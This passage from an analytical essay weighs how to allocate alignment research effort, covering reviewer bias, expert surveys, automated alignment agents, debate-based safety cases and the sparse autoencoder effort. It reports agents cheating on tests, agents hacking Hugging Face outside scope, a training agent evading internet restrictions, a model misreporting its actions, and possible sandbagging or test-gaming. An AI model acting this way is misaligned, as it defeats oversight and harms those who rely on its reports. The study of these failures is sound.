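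Citations would be an even worse measure of success in a concentrated field. If 90 of 100 researchers work on agenda A, papers on A will get more citations because more people are writing papers that could cite them. Experts could then predict citation counts just by guessing which agenda would be popular.

### Reviewers and unfamiliar ideas

Random error in reviewers' scores would matter less if it fell equally on all proposals. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this by running a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 researchers, some from outside the disease area, and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, giving 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

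Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, by as much as 1.1 points on a ten-point scale where the typical spread was 1.7. They estimate that if only the closest experts' scores had counted, proposals would have moved an average of more than 30 places in the ranking. They found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests, and they attribute the lower scores to experts noticing more of a proposal's faults.

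The most novel proposals also scored lower, by a similar amount, although a little novelty raised the score. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misunderstand ideas outside the established way of thinking. However, they could randomise who reviewed a proposal but not how novel it was, and they admit that very novel proposals may have worse prospects. To settle the question, someone would have to fund many of these proposals regardless of their scores and track the results.

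If the bias against novelty is real, expert ratings will tend to favour concentration on familiar approaches, and a funder who ranks alignment agendas by these ratings will mark down the newest ones. Ratings also depend on who gives them. An established agenda has many specialists who know its faults, while most people rating a new one will be outsiders, who are likely to be more lenient about faults but may not understand the idea. These two errors push ratings in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their sizes in alignment.

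### How accurate a ranking has to be

Suppose the funder in the invented example with 100 researchers knows that one approach has a 60% chance of working and the other 30%, but has to rely on experts to tell her which is which. The table shows how the chance that at least one approach works depends on how often the experts are right.

| Division of 100 researchers | Experts right | Experts wrong | Experts right 54% of the time | Experts right 80% of the time |
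|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on each | 67.4% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| 63 on the favourite | 68.2% | 64.8% | 66.6% | 67.5% |
| 90 on the favourite | 64.1% | 46.3% | 55.9% | 60.6% |

The 54% accuracy figure comes from the NIH grants and is only an illustration, since nobody knows how often experts rank alignment agendas correctly. At 54% accuracy, an equal split is about the best the funder can do. Moving as few as 13 people from an equal split to the favourite is only worthwhile if the experts are right at least 78% of the time. Putting 90 people on the favourite is worse than an equal split even if the experts are always right.

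The result changes if each approach needs all 100 people to reach its full chance of success. An even split then gives only about a 40% chance. Putting everyone on one approach chosen by coin toss gives 45%, and putting everyone on the experts' favourite gives 46% if they are right 54% of the time. So when an approach needs a very large team, concentration can be sensible even if nobody can tell which approach is better. The adviser's case for putting 90 people on A might hold even if judgements of A's promise are poor, but only with good evidence that small teams make little progress.

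### Asking alignment researchers

Several groups have asked specialists directly. In a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI. They invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of leading papers in those areas, and 53 took part, most of them rating only areas they knew well. For each area, the researchers said on a five-point scale how far they agreed with two statements:

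- Importance: solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a promise score with a maximum of 25. Research on how abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Evaluations of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons scored 20.22, and evaluations of deception and related behaviour scored 20.19. Overseeing and monitoring AI agents scored 19.70, and evaluations of hacking ability scored 19.13. Four of the top five areas are about predicting or measuring what models do, which supports the earlier case for funding better tests.

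The ranking is fragile. The researchers gave 546 assessments, or about five per area, and the top area's importance score came from three people, who all gave it 5. If one of them had given it 4, the area would have fallen to third place, and if two had, it would have dropped out of the top five. O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional for this reason. Multiplying the ratings also treats degrees of agreement as quantities, although "strongly agree" is not five times "strongly disagree".

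The promise scores are about the next $10 million of funding, so they are a poor guide to where most of a field should work. Eight areas, including eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows), scored high on importance but low on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need larger programmes that run for several years. A funder who followed the promise scores would pass over them, though they may be the areas that need a large team.

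The ratings also depend on who was recruited, since people who have published in an area usually chose it because they thought it worthwhile. This may be why 52 of the 53 rated at least one area 4 or more on both scales. A larger sample, like the roughly 125 alignment researchers who answered the survey described in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), would make the averages steadier but not the opinions more accurate. Checking the accuracy of researchers' ratings would require comparing them with results. The two years that O'Brien and colleagues asked about will not be over until early 2027, and even then people would have to agree on what counts as progress.

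Researchers also disagree about whether the field needs new approaches at all. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved, and Bowkis and colleagues agree.

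A funder who agreed with Garriga-Alonso that current strategies already work would have little reason to concentrate researchers on them, while one who agreed with Bowkis and colleagues would want researchers to work on the problems those strategies leave open.

### Trying ideas instead of judging them

If trials were cheap enough, a funder could try every idea instead of guessing which was best. The AI company Anthropic has tested something close to this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that do alignment research on their own, using the company's model Claude Opus 4.8, and gave the agents ten known failures to fix, including deception, flattering the user and giving in to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

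Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score, and tried again. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. It combined three to five tests, and a method that made no progress on any one of them scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one test hidden from the agents.

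For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Agents that tried to improve on only one test did not find methods that generalised.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. This is direct evidence that experienced researchers struggle to predict what will work, though it concerns single training methods for small models, not whole research agendas.

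Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison. Unlike the agents, the human researchers could not see their results and try again. The agents' figure is also too high because it is the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would exceed the method's true performance by more than two and a half times the typical error. The hidden test gives some protection against this, because the agents could not tune their methods to it.

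In 30 runs, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea to start from and let them abandon it after a fair trial. The results were no better than in 30 runs where the agents chose their own direction. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, not counting the computing power for training, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. For problems of this kind, trying many ideas is now cheaper than asking an expert for one, so the argument for parallel research is unusually strong here.

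Even when trials are cheap, people still have to judge what is worth trying. People chose the ten failures and checked the tests. Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly because public tests already existed, and contrast them with problems such as supervising systems more capable than people, where success is hard to measure. If cheap trials decided where effort went, it would go to agendas with good tests, whether or not those agendas matter most. Iterative alignment, which already has the most people, would probably gain the most.

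Tests can also mislead when the agents try to beat them. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they found cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score or building training data to resemble the test. They could recognise the cheating because they had written the rules and could read the code. On harder problems, Bowkis and colleagues expect errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. They distinguish this from a search that finds no solution, where everybody knows that it failed. A funder who ran thousands of inexpensive trials on such a problem could end up with a method that looks excellent but is wrong, have no way to tell, and trust it more than she would have on the advice of any panel of experts.

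## What accepting an alignment approach would take, and the case for committing earlier

The colleague in the funder's dispute wants to know whether agenda A is correct before 90 researchers move to it. That demand is ambiguous, because someone who accepts an alignment approach may be accepting any of three claims:

- an explanation of a model's behaviour is true;
- a technique works on today's models;
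- the technique will suffice for much more capable systems.

Evidence for one of these can leave the others open.

### Explanations and techniques

Explanations are the easiest to test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) quotes one agent as writing that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. One possible explanation is that agents copy one another even when they can tell that an action is out of bounds. Researchers could test this by rerunning the task in a sealed network, with each agent alone and then among agents that refuse to attack, and counting the attacks. If the results supported this explanation, researchers would still need a way to stop the copying.

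Researchers can also test whether a technique works on today's models, but tests are a weak guide to rare failures. If n independent tests produce no failures, a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate p is below about 3/n, the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5%. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be one in a thousand, which would mean a thousand failures a day in a system used a million times a day.

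The tests must also resemble real use. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. A model that has learned how testers work may therefore look safer than it is.

Good behaviour in one model does not guarantee it in the next. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the company's reasons in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was less honest about which actions it had taken than its predecessor, released less than a month earlier, and more likely to push ahead without the user's permission. The two models may have differed in several ways, so the case does not show which change was to blame. OpenAI found the fault by testing the new model, but nobody can test a system that does not exist yet.

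### Why nobody can test sufficiency beforehand

Building the more capable system would not remove the difficulty because, as Bowkis and colleagues explain, the decisive test would be too dangerous to run. People may also be unable to judge whether the system's answers are right. And a system with aims of its own would have reason to behave well during testing, so researchers would expect both a safe system and a deceptive one to pass.

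Tests on today's models still provide some evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a technique has a 20% chance of sufficing for much more capable systems, and that techniques that will suffice pass today's tests 90% of the time. How much a pass should change the 20% estimate then depends on how often techniques that will fail later pass now.

| How often a technique that will fail later passes today's tests | Chance, after a pass, that the technique will suffice |
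|---|---|
| 5% | 82% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 20% |

Optimists, who think aligning today's models is much like aligning later ones, have something like the top row in mind. The most pessimistic researchers have the bottom row in mind, where they would learn nothing from a pass. The two groups can agree about every experimental result and still disagree about whether to accept the technique, and more tests of the same kind will not resolve the disagreement.

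Researchers could learn something from past changes of model by checking how often a technique that worked on one generation failed on the next. Chen and colleagues ran a small version of this check when they tried their agents' methods on larger models. Their success is decent evidence about the next model of the same sort, but much weaker evidence about a system that people can no longer supervise, because no earlier change of model involved losing the ability to supervise.

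So a case for sufficiency has to be an argument in which test results are only some of the premises.

### A safety case built on debate

Engineers in safety-critical industries call such an argument a safety case. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system trained through debate. Several of them also contributed to *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute that recommends using these arguments to demonstrate an AI system's safety to decision-makers.

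The argument that a system is safe has to change as systems become more capable. A developer can argue that a weak system is unable to do serious harm, and that safeguards would stop a stronger one if it tried. When neither is true, the developer has to argue that the system will not cause serious harm even though it could. Buhl and colleagues describe their sketch as the first detailed one for this last kind of argument.

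They imagine an AI company using a slightly superhuman system for AI research, and worry that the system might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. One copy advises the developers but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours, this second copy sends back something like a research paper that would have taken people one or two weeks, and the developers reset the data centre.

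During training, the AI that the human judge favours in a debate gets the reward. In the version that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one AI, called Alice, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, gives each claim a probability. They want rules under which honesty is the best strategy for both. The company would then have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play.
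2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a fixed limit.
4. With errors that rare, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The fourth claim depends on the stakes being low, which means that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Buhl and colleagues borrow a result from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the delay before the developers retrain the system, and T the number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the system's total shortfall compared with an aligned system grows no faster than

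ρ × k × √T

When T quadruples, this limit only doubles, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. If a single decision can be catastrophic, ρ is enormous and the formula is not reassuring. The sketch therefore keeps the system in a sealed data centre and excludes questions that depend on value judgements.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can turn their sketch into a strong alignment argument with current techniques. Even a completed version would cover one system, assumed not to be extremely superhuman, doing one kind of work. A developer who accepted it would be agreeing that debate is good enough for that use, and would need a new argument for a stronger system or a riskier job. The colleague's question of whether agenda A is correct may have no single answer, because A could be good enough for one system and not for the next.

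### Turning the gaps into research problems

The sketch is useful now because it shows what is missing. Its main assumptions are all things that somebody could work on.

| Assumption | How it could fail | What researchers would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not hold back in training | It avoids strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them | A way to detect the missing reward, such as training Bob further against an unchanged Alice to see whether Alice's reward drops |
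| Debaters cannot win with obscure falsehoods | One of them gives a false argument whose flaw neither AI can find with realistic computing power | Rules under which such arguments lose |
| People judge well | Judges reward wrong answers | The kinds of question on which human judgement is reliable enough |
| The stakes are low | A few errors add up to serious harm | A setting that limits what the system can affect |

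Buhl and colleagues think a new set of debate rules avoids the obscure falsehoods. The rules are useful only for questions whose answers do not change much when the probabilities change slightly. For other questions, the debate returns no answer. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system is not deliberately underperforming, and Buhl and colleagues strongly expect the solution to need new methods for looking inside the model.

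In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate in the easier case, where the debaters had information that the judges lacked. By 2025, this gain had not carried over to debates in which the judges knew as much or nearly as much as the debaters. A future system's advantage over its judges might come from better reasoning rather than extra information, so the successful experiments may not have tested the case that matters.

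The standard for accepting an approach can guide how researchers pursue it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three of the four claims each have a 90% chance of being true and the fourth has a 40% chance, in each case assuming the others hold. The whole argument would then have a 29% chance of being sound. Making one of the strong claims certain would raise this only to 32%, but raising the weak claim to 60% would raise it to 44%. Unless the weak claim is much harder to strengthen, researchers should work on it first.

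A list like this also lets researchers judge whether an agenda is getting closer to the field's main goal, which Laudan's rate of progress does not, because they can count the gaps that remain. Researchers who deny that closing those gaps would be enough can point to the step they reject. Some alignment researchers have asked for agreement only on whether an agenda would help if it succeeded, not on which agenda is most likely to succeed.

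The list helps the adviser somewhat. If asked what 90 people could do on agenda A that 30 could not, the adviser could point to gaps that separate teams could fill at the same time. But if all the other gaps depended on one unsolved problem, most of the 90 would be waiting for a few colleagues to solve it.

But a safety case can also be a reason to keep working on other agendas. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the argument from debate with independent arguments, such as tests of how a system behaves when it has a tempting chance to misbehave, or studies of its internal workings. Each argument might have flaws, but together they might still make a decent case. If the field moved almost everyone to debate, it would have few independent arguments to add, so concentrating on debate would make debate harder to accept.

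### Safety cases at OpenAI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for mostly justifying a system after developers have built it. The practice comes from safety-critical industries, where a safety case helps engineers find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, because Buhl and colleagues wrote it before the kind of system it covers existed and used it to plan research. It is more serious for a company that writes its first safety case shortly before a launch, when it has a product to defend.

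In September 2026, OpenAI moved the argument to an earlier stage by setting out how it would make a safety case for training a new model. It had paused some of its work after an agent in training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI said it was trying to put the plan into practice. Mowshowitz did not know whether this would be enough, but he thought that full implementation would put the industry far ahead of where it was.

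OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research on alignment from reliance on it. OpenAI works on alignment techniques throughout, but writes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". While developing a model, it therefore depends mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. It relies more on alignment as first employees and then customers use the model, and it asks for a safety review before each new stage.

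OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have also proposed that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. For the first level, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor how the models work, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities rise. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the levels. Its merit is that developers would have to meet a series of smaller demands instead of proving that a technique will work on any future system, which is impossible.

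### Working on ideas that nobody would bet on

The problem of innovation applies to safety cases too, since somebody has to work on the gaps in a safety case before anyone can accept it. A deadline makes it more important to start early. If researchers need five years to find a way to show that a system is not deliberately underperforming, and developers build the system in four, the method will come too late.

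In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (April 2022), Adam Shimi, then at the alignment start-up Conjecture, wrote that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal but still wanted people to put more work into many of them. He saw no contradiction in this, because research usually advances through partly wrong ideas that later researchers correct, reuse or mostly throw away, and rarely through one clearly correct insight.

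Shimi borrows his title from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Andrew Wiles later proved the conjecture the two had formulated, and used it to prove Fermat's last theorem. Shimi reviews the alignment proposals of his day, naming a doubt and a benefit for each. One aims to elicit a model's latent knowledge. He disagrees with how its inventors stated the problem and with every solution they proposed, but he values it because it pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain why they could not.

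Shimi comes very close to the philosophers' distinction between pursuit and acceptance, though he doesn't use those words. Refusing to bet on a proposal is refusing to accept it, and wanting more work on it is judging it worth pursuing. He also values failed proposals for the reason given in Nyrup's account of expected gain, which counts an informative failure as a benefit.

One commenter on the post accepted that many great ideas first looked like garbage, but guessed that many bad ideas had too. Like the ulcer story, Shimi's examples leave out the failures. The same commenter noted that most of the historical ideas proved useful for something, whereas alignment researchers need ideas that solve one particular problem. This second objection is more damaging because it makes the history much less reassuring than it seems. Shimi did expect a tight deadline of 5 to 15 years, and took it as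 a reason to learn faster.

Another commenter thought Shimi had overlooked the possibility that the problem has no solution. Mathematicians have sometimes made progress by proving that what they were attempting was impossible. A field that assumes its problem is solvable should have at least a few people trying to prove that it isn't. Shimi later told the commenter that he was open to such work.

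Whatever its weaknesses, this argument supports committing early to research, but not to a single approach. Shimi thinks that any one angle yields only limited evidence, so a field needs people who look from different angles. He considers it a mistake to ask which alignment researcher one would most like ten copies of. The adviser who wants 90 people on agenda A can cite him against the colleague who demands proof, but not to justify assigning that many people to one agenda.

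### Results that rival camps would recognise

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa has proposed that researchers who want their approach to earn a larger share of the field should find out which problems other camps consider important, then solve those with their own methods. He takes from Kuhn that a paradigm wins its status by solving problems that the whole field regards as acute, including people who favour other approaches. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had advised people in a field without a paradigm to spend a lot of effort explaining their concepts and strategies, so that a shared framework could eventually form. Kwa thinks this gets the order wrong, and that talking to colleagues is useful mainly for learning what the problems are.

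This resembles Rachel and Larry Laudan's idea that a field agrees when one theory satisfies everybody's standards. It also gives the funder something to look for, since a result that impresses A's critics is better evidence than one that impresses A's supporters. But Kwa does not separate pursuing an approach from accepting it. He reads a paradigm as an approach that has been proven to work, while Kuhn also thought that its first supporters had to choose it for its promise. Kwa's advice covers how an approach could win over the field, but not how many people should work on it until then.

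His advice also assumes that the camps recognise some of the same problems. This is doubtful given the rival ideals that Jha and colleagues distinguish, since one camp's success can worry another. Jha and colleagues recommend that conferences assign papers on different ideals to different pools of reviewers. Each paper would then get better-qualified reviewers, but fewer results would face a critic from another camp.

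Some researchers reply that the field agrees about ends, since everybody wants advanced AI that is good for humanity, and is confused only about means. Jha and colleagues consider a more careful version of this reply, in which the ideals differ but rarely conflict in practice. They accept that some projects, such as filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models, serve several ideals at once. But they have found no published argument that the ideals are broadly complementary, and even an outside evaluation can go wrong if it measures demographic bias when the real worry is whether a system can copy itself.

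They also observe, in Kwa's favour, that hardly anyone wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other ideals first must mostly think a takeover is unlikely. Evidence could in principle narrow that disagreement, because it is about facts. Kwa's advice is therefore sound where several camps share a problem, and the funder could start by listing those problems. But no result will persuade everyone to support work that only one camp values.

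In December 2024 Wentworth claimed that the field had gathered where progress is easy rather than where the hardest part of the problem lies. If he is right, fast progress on an agenda is a poor reason to send more people to it, because researchers gathered there for the easy progress. Kwa's test would have a similar bias, since easy problems produce impressive results more readily. On this view the field has already concentrated, without anyone deciding that the most popular approach was either correct or the most promising.

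A defender of current work can reply that researchers have to start where they can get results, and that they learn how models fail by studying the models they have. Shimi's argument that even an insufficient method can reveal something about the problem supports this reply. It is also hard to show that an area is easy in the damaging sense, because nobody knows what a solution will look like, and today's tractable problems may be part of it.

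Both sides could make their claims more precise by naming the step in a safety case that the work is meant to support. Experiments in which debaters know more than their judges are relatively easy, and they provide evidence about whether people can judge debates well, but not about whether a system is holding back during training. People could check, agenda by agenda, whether most new results support steps that were already fairly secure and hardly any support the weakest ones. If so, Wentworth's complaint would be justified.

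### Stricter rules for evidence

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie writes that while most AI researchers have to show that a system can do a task, alignment researchers have to show that no unacceptable failure will occur, even when an adversary or the system itself is working against them. He concludes that the more severe and irreversible the possible failures are, the stronger the evidence for a safety claim should be. He mentions the aviation standard of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, since alignment has no comparable accident statistics.

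Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring system for journals, funders and laboratories. One principle requires independent verification. In his pilot study of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results and nine discussed their limitations in some depth. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded the papers himself. He calculates that the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%, which would still leave most alignment findings without it.

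The code is meant to make a research record easy for outsiders to inspect and dispute. It does not certify that any system is safe. Navaie compares it to clinical research, where trials can't cover every patient but still make claims about treatments more reliable. The code covers how people document, check and rely on safety claims, so it applies when they decide whether to accept and depend on a method. Navaie also says that researchers should scrutinise every safety claim as though it were false. That is reasonable for a method that a company is about to depend on, but it would be a bad rule for choosing projects, because a new agenda has no verified results.

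The risk is real because funders are among the intended users of the scores. A funder who ranked agendas by them would favour those old enough to have replications, and the problem of innovation would return. Navaie's code includes a scheme for applying its principles in tiers, which might allow for this. The simplest safeguard would be for funders to use the scores to decide how much to trust a result, but not whether to fund an early project.

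Independent verification also needs people. If 90 of 100 researchers work on agenda A, the other ten can hardly check what the 90 produce. A funder could ask some of the 90 to check their colleagues' work. They would catch errors in code or statistics, but they would be less likely to question an assumption that everyone working on A shares. So a funder who plans to accept A one day has reason to pay some of A's critics now.

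### The cost of working on alignment at all

In a November 2026 paper, Großmann argues that alignment is poorly defined, that nobody can solve it in general, and that solving it would not be enough to keep society safe. He writes that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures people already need. He wants money to go now to reducing harm from AI and making institutions more resilient, and he asks readers to examine the opportunity costs of technical approaches.

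Großmann's case against a general solution is partly mathematical. Computer scientists have shown that checking whether a neural network has certain desired properties can take an impractical amount of computation, and that no general procedure can do it for sufficiently expressive systems. Finite tests can't certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. He also points out that good behaviour in one system may not carry over to a group. In one study, organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria.

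Großmann acknowledges that his mathematical results describe the worst case and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to check. The kind of safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch covers a restricted setting and allows for some errors. His results therefore rule out a guarantee that agenda A will work everywhere, which few careful people expected, but not evidence good enough for a particular use. His point about groups is harder to answer, because the sketch concerns a single system in one company, and a society with many interacting systems would not fit its assumptions.

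If no general guarantee is possible, the colleague's demand for proof that A is correct cannot be met, at least when it means proof that A will suffice for any future system. This is not a clear victory for the adviser, because it also lowers the most that A could achieve and so weakens the case for putting 90 people on it. Großmann's argument weakens the case for an agenda that would be valuable only as a complete solution far more than the case for one whose partial results are useful by themselves.

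Großmann comes close to the distinction between pursuit and acceptance when he grants that much alignment research gives useful insight into how models fail. Given that concession, his claim that alignment is unsolvable doesn't show that people should do less of it. Medicine has no prospect of abolishing disease, but that is no reason to close a laboratory that is making progress against one disease. He needs to compare what another researcher or another million dollars would achieve in alignment with what it would achieve in preparing institutions. He gives reasons to think that preparing institutions is neglected, but he doesn't estimate what the extra resources would achieve in either area. The funder would face the same problem here as with agendas A and B, with even less agreement about what counts as success.

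## Three cases in which alignment effort was concentrated

Alignment researchers have put a great deal of effort into approaches that nobody had shown to be correct. Three cases from 2023 to 2026 are well documented. Much of one subfield took up sparse autoencoders, a tool for looking inside models. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team with a single plan. Researchers from rival companies jointly asked for investment in monitoring the reasoning that models write out in words.

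These cases can show what reasons people gave for committing to one approach and whether later events undermined those reasons. They can't show how often concentration is worthwhile, because people remember them partly for the disappointment or public argument that followed, and nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved elsewhere. This section leaves out the largest concentration in the field, on iterative alignment, because companies would probably have funded much of that work anyway.

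### The hope behind sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers learn little by reading the list directly. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small extra network that translates it. One part converts the activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and another part rebuilds the original activations from that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, give the standard quantity that training minimises:

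squared error of the rebuilt activations + λ × total size of the non-zero entries

A larger λ makes the SAE use fewer entries, which researchers call latents. They look at the texts that activate each latent and try to name the concept it stands for. An SAE may have more than 100,000 latents, of which perhaps 32 to 150 are active at a time.

If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) worked perfectly, researchers could translate any state of a model into a short list of concepts. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), this hope drew the company's interpretability team to SAEs, because such a translation would make many other tasks far easier. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind listed the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Interpretability researcher Sam Marks thinks many people, perhaps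 most, saw SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate account of what a model computes.

The evidence at the time was encouraging but limited. The method built on decades of research on sparse coding, and in small models its latents represented a single concept more often than individual neurons did. By mid-2024 researchers could extract latents from models with billions of parameters, but nobody had a list of a language model's true concepts to check them against. So the case for the effort was the method's promise, mainly the size of the possible benefit. Weitzman's rule for choosing what to investigate can justify this kind of decision, provided that researchers find out reasonably soon whether the method has failed.

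For a long time, researchers mostly judged a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how accurately it reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active latents, and new designs kept improving on this measure. Google DeepMind now regards its reliance on the measure as a significant tactical mistake. It is unclear what a smaller reconstruction error means if the error never reaches zero, and the team felt it had learned little about its original question in the six months after Anthropic's influential 2023 paper on SAEs.

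*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later showed how badly the measure can mislead. On artificial data whose true features were known, three of four leading designs captured about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Training can even reward a worse list of concepts. In an example from Barez and colleagues, one latent stands for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active when the model reads "short", but the SAE can fold the general latent's contribution into the specific one, rebuild the activations about as well, and incur a smaller penalty. The "starts with S" latent then fails to respond to "short".

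SAEs would have been worth pursuing in those years by Laudan's rate-of-progress criterion, because researchers were steadily solving the problems they had set themselves. But few people outside the approach needed those problems solved.

### The test behind Google DeepMind's decision

The team eventually asked whether SAEs could help with a task people cared about for other reasons. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Some of the requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They trained classifiers on the activations of a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the training prompts did not include.

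The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Each score in the table is the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

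| What the classifier used | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations at one layer (linear probe) | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit even the training prompts | Worse than the linear probe, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| The activations as rebuilt by the SAE | About 0.002 below the linear probe | About 0.05 below the linear probe |

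The SAEs did worst where the team had expected them to do best. The last row suggests this is partly because the SAE loses relevant information when it rebuilds the activations. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The test was slightly unfair to SAEs, because Smith and colleagues had used them to find a flaw in the data and then fixed it before training the probes. One latent seemed to detect question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. Without the fix, the probes might have learned to rely on that difference. Smith and colleagues could not say why the SAEs lost. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, which would be a basic problem for the method, or these SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly, which better training might fix.

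For these reasons they did not think the result was enough to change direction. They also considered negative results from other projects that tried to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. SAEs had beaten good rival methods in only a few cases, mostly on narrow or contrived tasks. The researchers argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a convincing use for them. This resembles the no-alternatives argument for string theory, since in both cases a failed search is evidence only to the extent that people have searched hard. Many people had looked for uses for SAEs, and they had strong motives to succeed.

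*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. SAEs at first looked useful for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the Google DeepMind team co-wrote the paper, so the two results are less independent than they may look. But the researchers had hoped for the opposite result. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled them until they tried hard to find a strong rival method.

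Google DeepMind's team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had "somewhat over invested" in the method, but they did not call it useless or tell everyone to stop, and they said they might return to it if someone made progress on its main faults. The team thought its next researcher would do more good elsewhere, a judgment about what to pursue that did not require deciding whether the faults were fixable.

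Marks objected that the test gave little evidence about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because accidental patterns can also be concepts that people understand. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He added that when an ordinary method beats an SAE, people should usually become less confident in interpretability as a whole. Nanda replied that the combined evidence had changed his mind, and that a large gap on a task people care about still counted against SAEs.

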